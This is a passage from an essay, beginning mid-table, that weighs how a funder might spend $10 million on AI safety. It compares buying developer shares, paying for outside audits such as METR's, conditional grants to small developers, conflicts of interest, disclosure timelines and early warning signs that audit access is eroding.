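| *V*, value of the change | $500 million | $500 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| *S*, side effects | none | $2 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Net value | $0.5 million | $13 million | $20 million | $10 million |
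| Cost to the funder | about nothing | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Gain | $0.5 million | $3 million | $10 million | none |

### A leading developer with plenty of capital

Mowshowitz relays a critic's list that puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion. Ten million dollars is 0.002% of that, so the company has no financial reason to accept a small funder's conditions. If the funder buys shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them, so the purchase doesn't speed up the company. It also gives the funder almost no leverage. The chance that it causes the change is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. The funder can expect to sell the shares for roughly what it paid, so even this small chance leaves a gain.

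The same $10 million would buy a substantial audit. Business Standard reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and at that rate the money would pay six people for about three years, before computing and other costs. With the table's figures, the audit has a 3% chance of causing the change (0.60 × 0.10 × 0.5). That chance is worth $15 million. Subtracting $2 million for side effects such as false reassurance leaves $13 million, which is $3 million more than the audit costs.

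The audit's advantage is only $2.5 million, and fairly small changes to the assumptions would reverse it. The funder would do better to buy the shares, or to keep the money for a better opportunity, if the chance of a hearing fell from 60% to below 50%, if *C* fell from 10% to below about 8%, or if *A* rose from 50% to above about 58%. The chance of a hearing is the easiest of these to check in advance, because it depends largely on whether the developer has signed an access agreement. *A* would rise if another donor was ready to pay for the same audit.

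Some shareholders may have far more influence than is assumed in the table. If the founders trusted an investor enough to raise its chance of success after a hearing from 2% to 12%, buying shares would be as good as the audit. Even Jaan Tallinn did not think he had that much influence, so most funders should not assume that they do.

### A small developer that wants help

In the second case, the developer wants to test its models properly but is running out of money and can't afford to. Its models are less capable, so the change is worth $100 million instead of $500 million. The funder offers a $10 million grant in yearly instalments, each depending on the agreed tests and repairs. The alternative is to spend $2 million a year on outside audits for five years.

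The developer would probably welcome either offer. The grant is more likely to change the developer's conduct, because the developer also needs engineers to repair whatever the auditors find. Before side effects, the grant is worth $30 million and the audits $12 million. But the grant also keeps the developer in business and may help it train stronger models sooner. The table lists this harm as $10 million, which leaves the grant worth $20 million, still well above the audits.

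If the harm was $20 million, the grant would be no better than the audits, and neither would be worth more than it cost. People who disagree about how dangerous it is to speed up AI could therefore reach opposite answers from the same facts about the company. The table gives the grant a 50% chance of bringing about the change after a hearing, but that figure applies only while the developer needs the funder. If another investor offered money without conditions, the chance could easily fall below one in three, which would also reverse the answer.

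Small developers can also become large ones, as OpenAI did after Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017. Growth would make a developer's good habits more valuable, but it would also increase the harm from the funder's help in growing the company. A funder that expects rapid growth should negotiate conditions that survive later funding rounds, because it will have little power to renegotiate them.

The funder should run the calculation for smaller sums too. If a single $2 million audit achieved half as much as five, its net value would be $5 million and the gain would be $3 million, with $8 million left to spend elsewhere.

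### How much money auditors can use

The calculations assume that $10 million buys $10 million worth of auditing, which may not be true. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Its recent $71 million in commitments comes to more than $1.4 million per employee, although the money may cover several years. In an older appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR said that fundraising partly limited its recruiting, but its founder, Beth Barnes, now blames a shortage of talent.

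More money can still raise salaries. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. But if several evaluators bid for the same few researchers, donors will mostly pay more for the same amount of auditing. Developers can bid too. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in economics, philosophy and political science, which ranges from $80,000 to $124,000. He suspects that access attracts outside experts even more than pay does, because they can see the most advanced work only from inside. An evaluator with employee-level access can offer its staff some of that view, so better access terms may help it recruit.

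AI models cannot yet fill the gap. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI agents can help read thousands of transcripts, but people still have to decide what is worth testing and check what the agents report.

Some testing costs do not depend on hiring. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing each of several agents on a single cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of another benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.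 A grant could cover those purchases, but it would also put money into a market that supplies attackers.

A funder who can spread spending over several years could help train more auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also propose tiered credentials, with specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without credentials could still do limited work on an audit and learn on the job. Legal risk also limits supply, since a small auditor might decline to audit the most dangerous systems for fear that a company would sue over a damaging report. A donor could promise to pay the legal costs of an auditor that had worked in good faith.

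Nobody publishes regular figures on how much auditing the field can do. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, among others, to pay for collecting them and for testing whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This work would be inexpensive and would help every later funder decide whether to spend the next dollar on audits or training.

For now, $10 million is a large sum for most organisations in the field. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for evaluation projects expected grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Brundage's institute AVERI wanted $13 million for a staff of 14, and had raised $7.5 million when it launched. A funder could divide the sum among several groups and pay each in stages as it hires people and signs access agreements. Spreading the money would also reduce the field's dependence on METR, which, according to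 ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, has a "monopoly on trust". If METR made a serious mistake or lost its access, few other groups could take over.

### Making an audit a condition of investment

An investor can make a yearly outside audit a condition of funding a developer. This combines the investor's leverage with the auditor's expertise, and it especially suits the small developer in the second case. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the funder could set aside $1 million to $2 million of its $10 million for a moderately thorough audit and invest the rest. A leading developer would probably ignore the same demand from a small investor, but might listen if several of its largest investors or suppliers made it together.

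The main danger is that the investor, like the developer, will want a good result. A favourable audit could raise the price at which the developer next sells shares, so both might prefer a lenient auditor. Neither should choose the auditor or edit the report. An independent body could choose the auditor, with the fee paid in advance. The auditor should report to the developer's whole board and publish its own summary, or the audit will amount to a private inspection for the investor's benefit.

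The agreement should also stop the next instalment automatically if the developer refuses access or ignores a serious finding, and other investors should not be able to waive this condition.

### Paying auditors while holding shares

A funder may want to use profits from AI shares to pay for audits of the same companies. If the funder holds $10 million in a developer's shares and a harsh audit report lowers the share price by 5%, it loses $500,000. With $3 billion in shares, it would lose $150 million, far more than the audit costs.

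Evaluators disagree about how strict to be with donors who have ties to developers. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, while The Decoder reports that AVERI has accepted them. Brundage sees these donors as people who know the companies' problems and want more accountability. AVERI's policy is easier to defend because AVERI doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, but its donors have the same financial interest as the ones METR refuses.

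A funder that owns shares in a company being audited should ideally sell them before funding the auditor. If it keeps them, it should disclose them to the auditor and the public, and give through a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. It should also commit several years' money in advance, so that it can't cut funding in response to a critical report. It should never see draft findings about the company. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a funder that sold them after reading a damaging draft could be breaking insider trading laws as well as compromising the audit.

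### Private talks with a public report to follow

A developer is more likely to take a private conversation seriously if it knows that a public report will follow. Security researchers already tell a company about a flaw in its software, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. An AI auditor could work in the same way, sharing its findings with the developer and agreeing on a date to publish both what it found and what the developer had fixed. Before that date, the funder could urge the developer to act.

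This works only if publication is not negotiable. If the funder drops the report in return for a promise, the public loses the information and the developer learns that a promise is enough to prevent publication. The auditor should therefore control the report and set the publication date before it knows the results. It can leave out details that would help an attacker, but should say that it has done so. It should also give every company the same amount of time, since extra time for a friendly company would look like a favour.

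Comparisons between companies would add to the pressure, as they seem to have done in the face analysis audits. But in its Frontier Risk Report, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies on safety or capabilities. That may have made it easier to get them all to take part. A funder who relies on public embarrassment should find out before paying whether the auditor will name and compare companies.

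### Early signs that a route is failing

An auditor's access often deteriorates before its conclusions do. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release, often through a single capped connection shared with other testers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these limits to the fact that the arrangement is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. A funder should worry if each agreement gives the auditor less time than the last, or if the auditor starts to avoid questions that might annoy the developer.

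Redactions can also grow until readers can't check the main conclusion. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report. One heavily redacted report may be unavoidable, but if the next is no clearer, the funder is paying mainly for the auditor's reputation. Other bad signs are a recommendation that reappears year after year, a grant that sits unspent because the auditor can't hire, and senior auditors who leave to join the company they examined.

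Failure tends to be harder to notice with direct engagement, because friendly meetings can continue for years. The funder should worry if it learns about major decisions from the news, or if it can't name one decision that its involvement changed. It should also check whether the developer's own safety spending has fallen since the grant. A new funding round is risky, since the developer may ask to drop old conditions just when it no longer needs the funder. The funder's own conduct can also be a warning sign, for example if it praises the company in public but objects only in private.

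The funder can act on these signs more easily if it has decided in advance how it will respond. It might move the money elsewhere if the auditor has no signed access agreement after six months, or stop paying a developer that has missed two agreed repairs. Someone with no shares in the company and no friends there should make that judgement.
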